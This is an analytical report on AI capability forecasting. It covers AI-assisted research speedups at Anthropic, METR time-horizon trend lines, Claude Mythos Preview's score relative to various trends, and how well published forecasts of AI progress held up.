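With m at 1.5 and d at 1.25, the next generation takes 10 months and the one after it 8.3. If nothing else got in the way, any number of generations would fit into six years. With m at 1.5 and d at 2, the next generation takes 16 months, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up research as much as in the first case. When both are 1.5, every generation takes 12 months, so the trend line stays straight while AI contributes more and more of the work.

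An unchanged rate is therefore only weak evidence about how much AI helps with research, though it is better evidence that the help has not yet more than offset the growing difficulty of research. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took him a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks to shared code libraries and other tools. His productivity on those tasks had, in a loose sense, risen 365-fold, and the field had needed gains of that kind to keep progress roughly constant.

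### Anthropic's evidence of feedback

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how much the company's research had come to depend on Claude. By Wiblin's account of the data, Claude wrote 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about research directions, using AI models to assess its suggestions. Claude would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time in cases where researchers thought they had chosen the wrong one, but only 20% of the time where they thought they had chosen well. Wiblin doesn't think that instant, unlimited code would necessarily double the speed of research, because coding is only part of the work and takes up a shrinking share of staff time.

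In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In the spring, Todd had thought that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. He later extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with full automation plausibly close by the end of that year.

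The 26% alone does not imply a large speedup. If the work that Claude led had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have run at 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times its old speed. Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, so the total effect could have been larger. Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks and completes none autonomously.

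Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, also from September, reported no sustained doubling of the rate of progress, but Zvi says its estimate was a speedup of at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later examined the company's position on the models it had in mid-July. METR agreed that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

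### Naam's reply

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but denies that this points to an explosion. Some people infer an acceleration from Claude's growing role, or from a model as strong as Astra. Naam replies that the level has risen without any increase in the rate. Astra's on-trend ECI score is consistent with this.

Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) summarises his other reasons. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up an acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. OpenAI's data also suggest that its models can do only short pieces of research without help. Naam still expects progress to be very fast compared with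 almost any other technology, and says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam about diminishing returns but not about the rate of progress. They find that AI progress has accelerated, while each unit of it has cost more than the last. In their model, ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. So a faster rate would not be enough to refute Naam's conclusion, because developers might be achieving it by spending more.

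The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the feedback could strengthen suddenly. In 2023, he says, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models do best, since both reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left. If so, the share of research that AI can lead may follow the steeper column of the table, and we can infer little about next year's feedback from today's weak feedback.

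Naam, by contrast, thinks superhuman mathematics doesn't bring superhuman judgement elsewhere. He expects superhuman AI in formal work, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. Patel and Naam therefore disagree mainly about how much of AI research a computer can check. Coding is largely checkable, but deciding which expensive experiment to run is much less so, and it may take months to find out whether the decision was right.

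### METR's measurement of the rate

The rate does seem to have changed within one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, put Anthropic's pace at about twice that of a year earlier. The report relies partly on the company's own version of the ECI. According to the passages Zvi quotes, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on that index since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speedup and found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months.

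METR also thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster pace began. The index covers well-specified tasks, on which AI does best. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

The employees' estimates of their productivity gains are much higher than the change in pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If a 12-fold gain in productivity produced a 1.9-fold gain in pace, each doubling of productivity made progress only about 20% faster.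 This figure is rough, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the newest model had been available for only part of the year. But it suggests that Naam is right about diminishing returns, even if he was wrong about the rate.

Outsiders can't fully check the finding. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

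Forecasters who believed that reaching this level of capability would speed up progress took the report very seriously. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance, now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that he had given a 4% chance could make a hypothesis up to 25 times as likely. Christiano, who had defended smooth trend lines against Yudkowsky in 2021, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

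By contrast, Naam argued that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such forecasts and AI's performance on real research inside OpenAI was growing. He used little of Anthropic's data because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Both camps could be right about what they measured, since models can improve faster on well-specified tasks while remaining poor at completing research on their own. A forecaster whose date for transformative AI depends on fully automated research would need to know how quickly progress on well-specified tasks leads to the ability to complete research independently.

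Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, is unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He writes that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them, whether or not its progress accelerates.

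## Which trend line a release is measured against

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. When METR added it to its time-horizon chart in May, forecasters disagreed about whether the model was on trend. METR estimated that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph. Marcus told people to calm down and cited a graph by Ramez Naam, saying that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers much more than software. Both reactions are defensible, because a score is on or off trend only relative to a particular line, and forecasters had several to choose from.

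### METR's three doubling times

METR's January 2026 release alone offers three lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, about 400 days before Mythos Preview. With a doubling time of D days, the expected horizon for Mythos Preview is

60 minutes × 2^(400/D)

The table shows the result for each doubling time. The last column starts instead from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, which came about 134 days before Mythos Preview.

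| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 4.1 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 8.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 22.9 hours | 15.2 hours |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on whether companies will build software instead of buying it, reports that METR's data file gives a central estimate of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the slowest line forecasts 4.1 hours, two doublings below that estimate. The middle line forecasts 8.3 hours, one doubling below it, and the fastest forecasts 22.9 hours, a little above it. METR's interval clearly excludes the slowest line's forecast and includes the fastest line's. It narrowly excludes the middle line's forecast, but that line's doubling time could be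 anywhere from 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts from 5.6 to 13.3 hours.

This comparison unfairly favors the fastest line. METR fitted that line in January 2026 to models from 2024 and 2025, so about 270 of the 400 days fall within the period it was fitted to. Nobody could have used it in February 2025 to predict the speed-up. Starting from Opus 4.5 is fairer, and all three forecasts then fall inside METR's interval, although the slowest barely does. The evidence against the slowest line comes mostly from models released during 2025, and Mythos Preview adds little to it.

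These comparisons are rough, because the starting figures date from before METR's March 2026 correction and the Mythos Preview figure from after it. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the maximum of 20%, the forecasts in the last column would fall to about 7, 9 and 12 hours, and the slowest trend line would no longer be consistent with the Mythos Preview figure.

Whether a release is above the trend line also depends on the success rate used. At 80% success, Malo and colleagues give Mythos Preview a time horizon of 3.1 hours. Marcus finds the 80% chart less ominous and points out that METR's tasks can still measure much longer horizons at that success rate, so the model had not made the measure completely unusable. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* had already noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 was above the line at 50% success but close to it at 80%.

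Marcus would like to see time horizons measured at a 95% or 99% success rate. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend to be similar at higher success rates, since it has been similar at 50% and 80%.

The kind of task changes the level even more. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, so a model could be on trend in all of them while its horizon is 16 hours in one and 15 minutes in another.

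### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview introduced a private variant of the ECI. Anthropic applies Epoch's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Claude models had improved steadily on this index for two years. According to Wiblin, Mythos Preview then brought six months of progress in three months. He found the graph showing this the most shocking one in the hundreds of pages released with the model.

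Anthropic later published figures that imply a somewhat larger jump. A line through its best models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old pace.

To check for acceleration, Anthropic split its series at an earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. It tried three splits and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. One high score is enough to produce a range like that. If every earlier model had been exactly on the old line, a split T years before Mythos Preview would give roughly

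ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

A split two months earlier gives 3.6, and a split eight months earlier gives 1.6. The jump is the same size in both cases, so a forecaster who takes either number as the new speed of progress is using a figure that depends mostly on where the split was.

Anthropic says it has few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score is less certain than those of its predecessors. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the jump look larger or smaller. It also says it does not know whether the faster trend will continue.

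Mythos Preview could be well above Anthropic's trend line and still be near Epoch's, because Epoch's line follows the best model from any company, while Anthropic's follows only Claude. If Anthropic's line had been four points below Epoch's (an invented figure), a model 5.8 points above Anthropic's line would be only 1.8 points above Epoch's, well inside Epoch's 90% range.

Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* argues that Claude models should be compared with each other. That is the right way to find out whether Anthropic's research has sped up. The industry trend line is more useful for forecasting when any company will build transformative AI, because a company that catches up with its rivals doesn't bring that date forward by the full amount of its jump.

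### A single jump or a faster rate

When AI makes six months of progress in three, the effect on a timeline depends on whether the faster rate lasts. Suppose that, at the start of those three months, transformative AI was 36 months away at the old rate. Three months later, 30 months' worth of progress remains. If the old rate returns, that progress takes 30 months, so the arrival date moves three months earlier, with no further shift. If the doubled rate lasts, it takes 15 months, and the date moves 18 months earlier.

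| Wait at the old rate, before the jump | Date moves earlier if the old rate returns | Date moves earlier if the rate stays doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| 120 months | 3 months | 60 months |

The choice of trend line matters most for people with long timelines. Someone who expected transformative AI in ten years might move their forecast by three months or by five years depending on the trend line, while someone who expected it within a year could almost ignore the choice.

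*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post written before METR had measured Mythos Preview, calculated what would happen if the new pace lasted and horizons doubled every month from that model onwards. For simplicity, it ignored the possibility that the model was an outlier. A 16-hour horizon would then reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 3.4 months, compared with 13.5 months if horizons doubled every four months.

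The post also put Mythos Preview's horizon at probably more than 40 hours, because the model had passed Anthropic's 40-hour threshold on two of three AI research tasks. METR's central estimate turned out to be less than half that. That estimate almost exactly matches the trend of doubling every four months, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours two months earlier.

Wiblin thinks an unusually large training run explains the jump. Anthropic seems to have trained Mythos Preview from scratch, and he passes on a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters as the Opus models. Under the scaling laws, a much larger model should perform better even if researchers have discovered nothing new. Companies increase model size in steps. They train a very large model, spend a year or two improving it, and train a larger one when they have enough chips and memory. If a company takes the next step sooner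 than the past pattern implied, the new model lands above the trend line, and later versions of it improve at the usual pace.

On this explanation, the jump happens once per training run, so the long-run rate should allow for some future jumps. Wiblin expects a new largest-ever model every year or two. If each added 5.8 points on top of 13.6 points a year, the average pace would be 16.5 to 19.4 points a year, or 21% to 43% faster than the old line. A forecaster shouldn't add the full increase if the old line already included such jumps, but that is hard to tell because the line is based on only eight models.

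Two later Claude models fit the explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, released within weeks of Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line, less than a month's progress. Zvi took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its extra size. But Opus 4.7 came too soon to show much about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. As the company had pointed out, Anthropic's slope measures the work that went into a model, and any help the model gives researchers can only show up in later models.

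The first successor to Mythos Preview came in June, in two configurations called Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). According to Wiblin, progress had returned to its earlier rate since Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic's staff had been using that model heavily in their research. He found this reassuring, but stressed that he had only two data points, two months apart.

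Two months of data provide only weak evidence about whether the rate has doubled. In that time, the old rate adds 2.3 points and a doubled rate adds 4.5. If scores on Anthropic's index scatter about as much as those on Epoch's, with a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points, a gain of 2.3 is only about 1.4 times as likely at the old rate as at the doubled one. A forecaster who had given 20% to a lasting doubling should therefore lower it to about 15%. If she began with a 36-month wait, her average date had moved six months earlier after Mythos Preview (0.2 × 18 months if the doubling lasts, plus 0.8 × 3 months if it doesn't). After Fable 5, it moves later by less than a month.

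The next release was Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published in July. It was not more capable overall than Fable 5, so it added no new record from which to measure the slope.

The cause of the jump also affects whether the faster pace would last. If AI had sped up the research, better AI should speed it up further, but a single human discovery might not be followed by another. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public. When Anthropic looked into early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were smaller than reported, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

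Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, partly because promising ideas still have to be tested on scarce chips. METR later found that progress at the company had sped up 1.9-fold, alongside a reported 12-fold gain in productivity, which suggests that Anthropic's calculation was probably too cautious.

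The 1.9-fold pace is also evidence that the change was more than a one-time jump. A jump of 5.8 points halfway through a year of otherwise steady progress would raise the measured pace to between 1.4 and 1.6 times the old one, depending on how the line is fitted. The jump alone could therefore explain a pace of 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval, but it explains 1.9 poorly. In July, Wiblin had said that nobody should be especially shocked if the next release showed progress speeding up again.

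### Measurement error in time horizons

METR's interval for Mythos Preview is wide because its test has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all 228 tasks, but few of them constrain the curve near the top of the range.

Repeating each task reduces the error less than independent runs would, because a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. If a model has an even chance of success on such tasks, running five of them once each measures its success rate with a standard error of 22 percentage points. Six independent runs of each task would cut this to nine points. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's data, calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would end in all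 successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so the true error is much closer to 22 points than to nine.

In spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a measured time horizon of about an hour and a half, people were already arguing about how much weight to give one measurement. One critic of METR's seven-month doubling trend noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour only 51 days earlier. At that pace, horizons would grow about fourfold every seven months instead of doubling. The critic also considered what would have happened if METR had measured o3 when OpenAI first announced it, in December 2024. On the steep line through o1 and o3, the best model would have had a horizon of about 4.6 hours by the following May, so actual progress would have looked far behind schedule rather than ahead of it.

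Others replied that nobody should draw a trend line through two points. One of the people behind METR's measurements listed ordinary reasons a model might land a couple of months, or a factor of two, off the trend. A company might change its release schedule, a model might suit METR's tasks or software unusually well, or a slightly better model might come out just before a much better one. METR uses public release dates, which are less arbitrary than the dates of its own tests, and the December version of o3 seems to have been a different model from the one METR tested in April. Another participant thought that the trend was reliable only over many releases and could not be used to date anything to within six months. On that view, o3 alone should have changed forecasts very little in either direction.

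The arithmetic supports the replies. Starting from 60 minutes, 51 days of growth gives 71 minutes if the doubling time is seven months and 79 minutes if it is 130 days. o3's score of 92 minutes was 30% above the first figure and 17% above the second, well within the measure's usual error of a factor of two. The critic later partly withdrew the objection after finding that the same score was basically on trend when the line was fitted without GPT-2 and GPT-3. That fit has a doubling time of about 130 days, nearly the same as METR's later figure for models since 2023.

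Longer series of models reduce these errors, but they don't help if the scale is uneven. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used data from 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same vertical distance on METR's chart.

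This especially affects the middle line, because it begins in 2023 with GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two sets of estimates nearly agree for the strongest models. If Nguyen and Fithian's curve is right, a constant doubling time since 2023 would mean that ability grew somewhat faster over time, because the later doublings required larger gains in ability than the early ones.

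They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and the rescaled scores almost matched METR's published horizons. So METR's chart seems to rank models well and space them sensibly, even where its units are misleading. But this may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has now. Doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours might be as easy as doubling it from four minutes to eight, or much harder than any doubling so far.

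### Testing a line on later models

Malo and colleagues tested an older trend line by fitting it only to leading models from 2023 and 2024 and comparing its forecasts with the horizons of later models. All eight later models had longer horizons than predicted. The median was 3.6 times the forecast, or nearly two doublings above it.

The eight misses in the same direction are closer to a single failed forecast than to eight, because if the slope was too shallow, every later model would land above the line. The chance of all eight doing so would be 1 in 256 only if the errors were independent. It is still a serious failure. A forecaster who kept the 2024 line would have called all eight models above trend, while one who refitted the line after each release could have called many of them on trend and hardly noticed how much the line had steepened.

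In their own updated fit, horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, with an interval from 102 to 154 days. They follow METR's rule of leaving out any model with a horizon above 16 hours, which excludes Mythos Preview. Because the rule removes only high scores, it will tend to hide an acceleration near the limit of the test.

Leaving Mythos Preview out of the fit at least makes it possible to compare the model with the trend line. The updated fit reaches a horizon of 40 hours in December 2026, which implies 17.4 hours in July. Mythos Preview reached that level about three months early, or three-quarters of a doubling ahead. The slower fit, which starts in 2019, does not reach that level until spring 2027.

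Under the updated fit, AI reaches 50% success on month-long tasks in September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Under the slower fit, it does so in November 2028. The choice of line therefore moves the date by 14 months, while moving the updated line up to pass through Mythos Preview would change it by only about three. Malo and colleagues caution that their intervals leave out the error from METR's choice of tasks, and that their test doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

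A forecaster who names her trend line and range in advance also has to specify the measure, the success rate and the models used to fit the line. She needs a rule for missing results too, because METR doesn't measure every important model. In May 2026, for example, it had no time horizons for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that the model would have a METR horizon of 16 hours. He based this on the relation between general capability scores and METR horizons in earlier models. METR's result a month later was very close. The success is modest, because any forecast between 8.5 and 55 hours would have fallen inside METR's interval. He also started from Mythos Preview's scores on other tests, so he was predicting how two measures would agree rather than how fast AI would improve.

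To tell a jump from a faster rate, a forecaster would have to write down what each implies for later models. She could have done this in April 2026 with Anthropic's index. The table assumes a record-setting model in October 2026 and, again, scatter like that of Epoch's index. It also covers the possibility that Mythos Preview's high score was a fluke and later models would return to the old line.

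| Explanation of Mythos Preview | Expected gain over it after six months | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A fluke | 1 point | up to 5 points |
| A single jump, then the old rate | 7 points | 2 to 11 points |
| A rate that stays doubled | 14 points | 9 to 18 points |

A gain of 15 points would have been clear evidence of a faster rate, but a gain of ten could have meant either a jump or a doubling of the rate. After a full year, the expected gains are about 14 and 27 points, and the ranges around them no longer overlap.

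## Whether forecasters had already expected the trend to continue

People who say they expected a release all along may be misremembering, as Gwern suspected of the researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3. A forecast written down beforehand shows what someone expected at the time. Several groups have published forecasts of AI test scores since 2021. Some didn't account for the trend, some predicted it about right, and some predicted faster progress than occurred.

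### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, published her predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5.

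Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks later. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours and then, after fixing a bug, at about 12, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the record had grown at a steady rate from five hours in January to 24 in December, it would have reached 12 hours in late July. Cotra wrote in early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), that her forecast had been much too conservative. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure them.

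She also explained that she got the 24-hour figure by using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and adding a little because the recent pace might be faster. The table shows her calculations for three paces, and the result for each pace if the calculation starts from Opus 4.6 instead.

| Period used for the pace | Doubling time | End of 2026, from 5 hours in January | End of 2026, from 12 hours in early February |
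|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 35 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours | 83 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 102 hours |

Her new guess matches the bottom right corner. At the pace her January median implied, 12 hours in February would have led to about 49 hours in December, and at the 2025 pace it would have led to about twice that. So roughly half of her revision came from the new score and half from choosing a faster line. She could have chosen that line in January, since the 2025 data already existed. She says she wasn't thinking about the faster pace, and that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven.

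Cotra could hardly have told from the score which line was right. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three paces predict between seven and nine hours for the date of Opus 4.6, and METR's interval contains all of those figures. She also didn't take the 12 hours literally, and gave more weight to the hardest tasks. By her count, METR's set had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six runs and four every time. AI agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although those projects had unusually precise specifications.

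Her January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up much better. She predicted that the top score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. A straight line between those scores reaches 164 on the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 or 167 depending on the edition. She made both forecasts on the same day, but only this one included the full trend.

### A capability forecast that moved and a timeline that didn't

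Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In March she kept the probability at 10%, although she had quadrupled her forecast for time horizons.

The two numbers can be consistent only if she changed her mind about what long horizons imply. Suppose full automation requires a horizon of at least 100 hours. In January she gave at most a 20% chance to horizons above 40 hours, so she gave at most 20% to horizons of 100 hours or more. A 10% chance of full automation therefore meant that it occurred in at least half of the futures with 100-hour horizons. By March she thought such horizons were more likely than not, so full automation could occur in at most one in five of those futures.

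Cotra gives reasons for such a change. AI research also needs judgement and creativity, and AI systems still seemed worse at these than human researchers. And very long tasks may not be as hard as they sound. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts, though it can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test. If most year-long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, the measured time horizon of an AI that can do the parts may suddenly become very long. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, a measure that would rise much more slowly.

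Her real estimate also seems to have dipped and then recovered. After her January post, other forecasters, including some with shorter timelines than hers, told her that 10% seemed a bit high. In March she wrote that it felt "in the right ballpark again". By then she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out early automation. Seven weeks of the year had also passed without it, so keeping the same figure for the remaining ten months was a slight increase.

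A forecast for a single calendar year is a poor way to tell whether a forecaster's timeline has changed. Cotra thought full automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026. Her probabilities for those longer periods could have risen considerably while her probability for 2026 stayed the same, but she didn't publish figures for them.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

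Cotra is one well-informed forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

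On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That result had already reached the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey began, so panelists could have known that a strong result was coming.

The experts had expected the slowest of the available trends to continue. They forecast that the record would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of 216 days, almost exactly the seven months in METR's original paper. At the pace METR measured from 2023 onwards, the record would have reached 5.8 hours.

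Their longer-range forecasts were slower than even the slow trend. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. For the experts' forecast to rise from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about two and a half to three years. The medians for different questions may not match any single panelist's forecasts, and some panelists may have doubted that METR could build enough hard tasks. But a typical expert on this panel can't easily claim to have already expected an on-trend model in 2027 or 2028.

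Opinions about the more distant future moved much less. In summer 2025 the institute had asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver on which electricity is an 8. When it repeated the question, the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. That is a small change for nine months in which AI moved from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, though the scale doesn't measure whether the panelists also expected the effects sooner.

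The panel's forecasts were further off in an earlier survey. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

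A reader's comment on that page makes the result look less dramatic. The section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, but together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the record is the highest score among several strong models, so luck tends to inflate it. The forecast was probably too low, but three extra problems can't show that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

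### Forecasts that expected more than the trend

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, by contrast predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), their group, the AI Futures Project, calculated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the predicted pace for each quantity, and put the overall figure at about 65%. The unweighted average was 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which the group considers less informative than direct signs of capability. It later revised its overall figure to about 75% as well.

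The pace differed widely between measures:

- On the software test SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score the group counted was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model that reached a superhuman coder in early 2027. Against the curve they had actually published, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66.
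- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- The predicted speedup of AI research was behind schedule, mostly because the group had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. The AI Futures Project explains that it published before METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

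How accurate a forecast looks depends on how one compares it with the result. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, called the same SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, three points below the predicted 85%. But the scenario had predicted a 13-point rise from 72%, and even this more generous score covers only ten of those points and came a month late.

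Progress in 2025 gave anyone who had believed the scenario a reason to lengthen their timeline, even though time horizons grew faster than METR's long-run trend. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the takeoff it placed in 2027 would begin around the end of that year. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated mid-2028. Greenblatt had lengthened his timeline in 2025 for much the same reason.

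Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Lifland himself had expected later dates, so a pace of 65% contradicted his forecast less than Kokotajlo's. Both had lengthened their timelines by the end of 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. The latest change, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was slight.

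### Forecasts that were about right

A survey taken around the end of 2024 comes closest to showing a group that had expected the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, with the results a year later. The last column gives the share of their 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80% if the forecasts were well calibrated.

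| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
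| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

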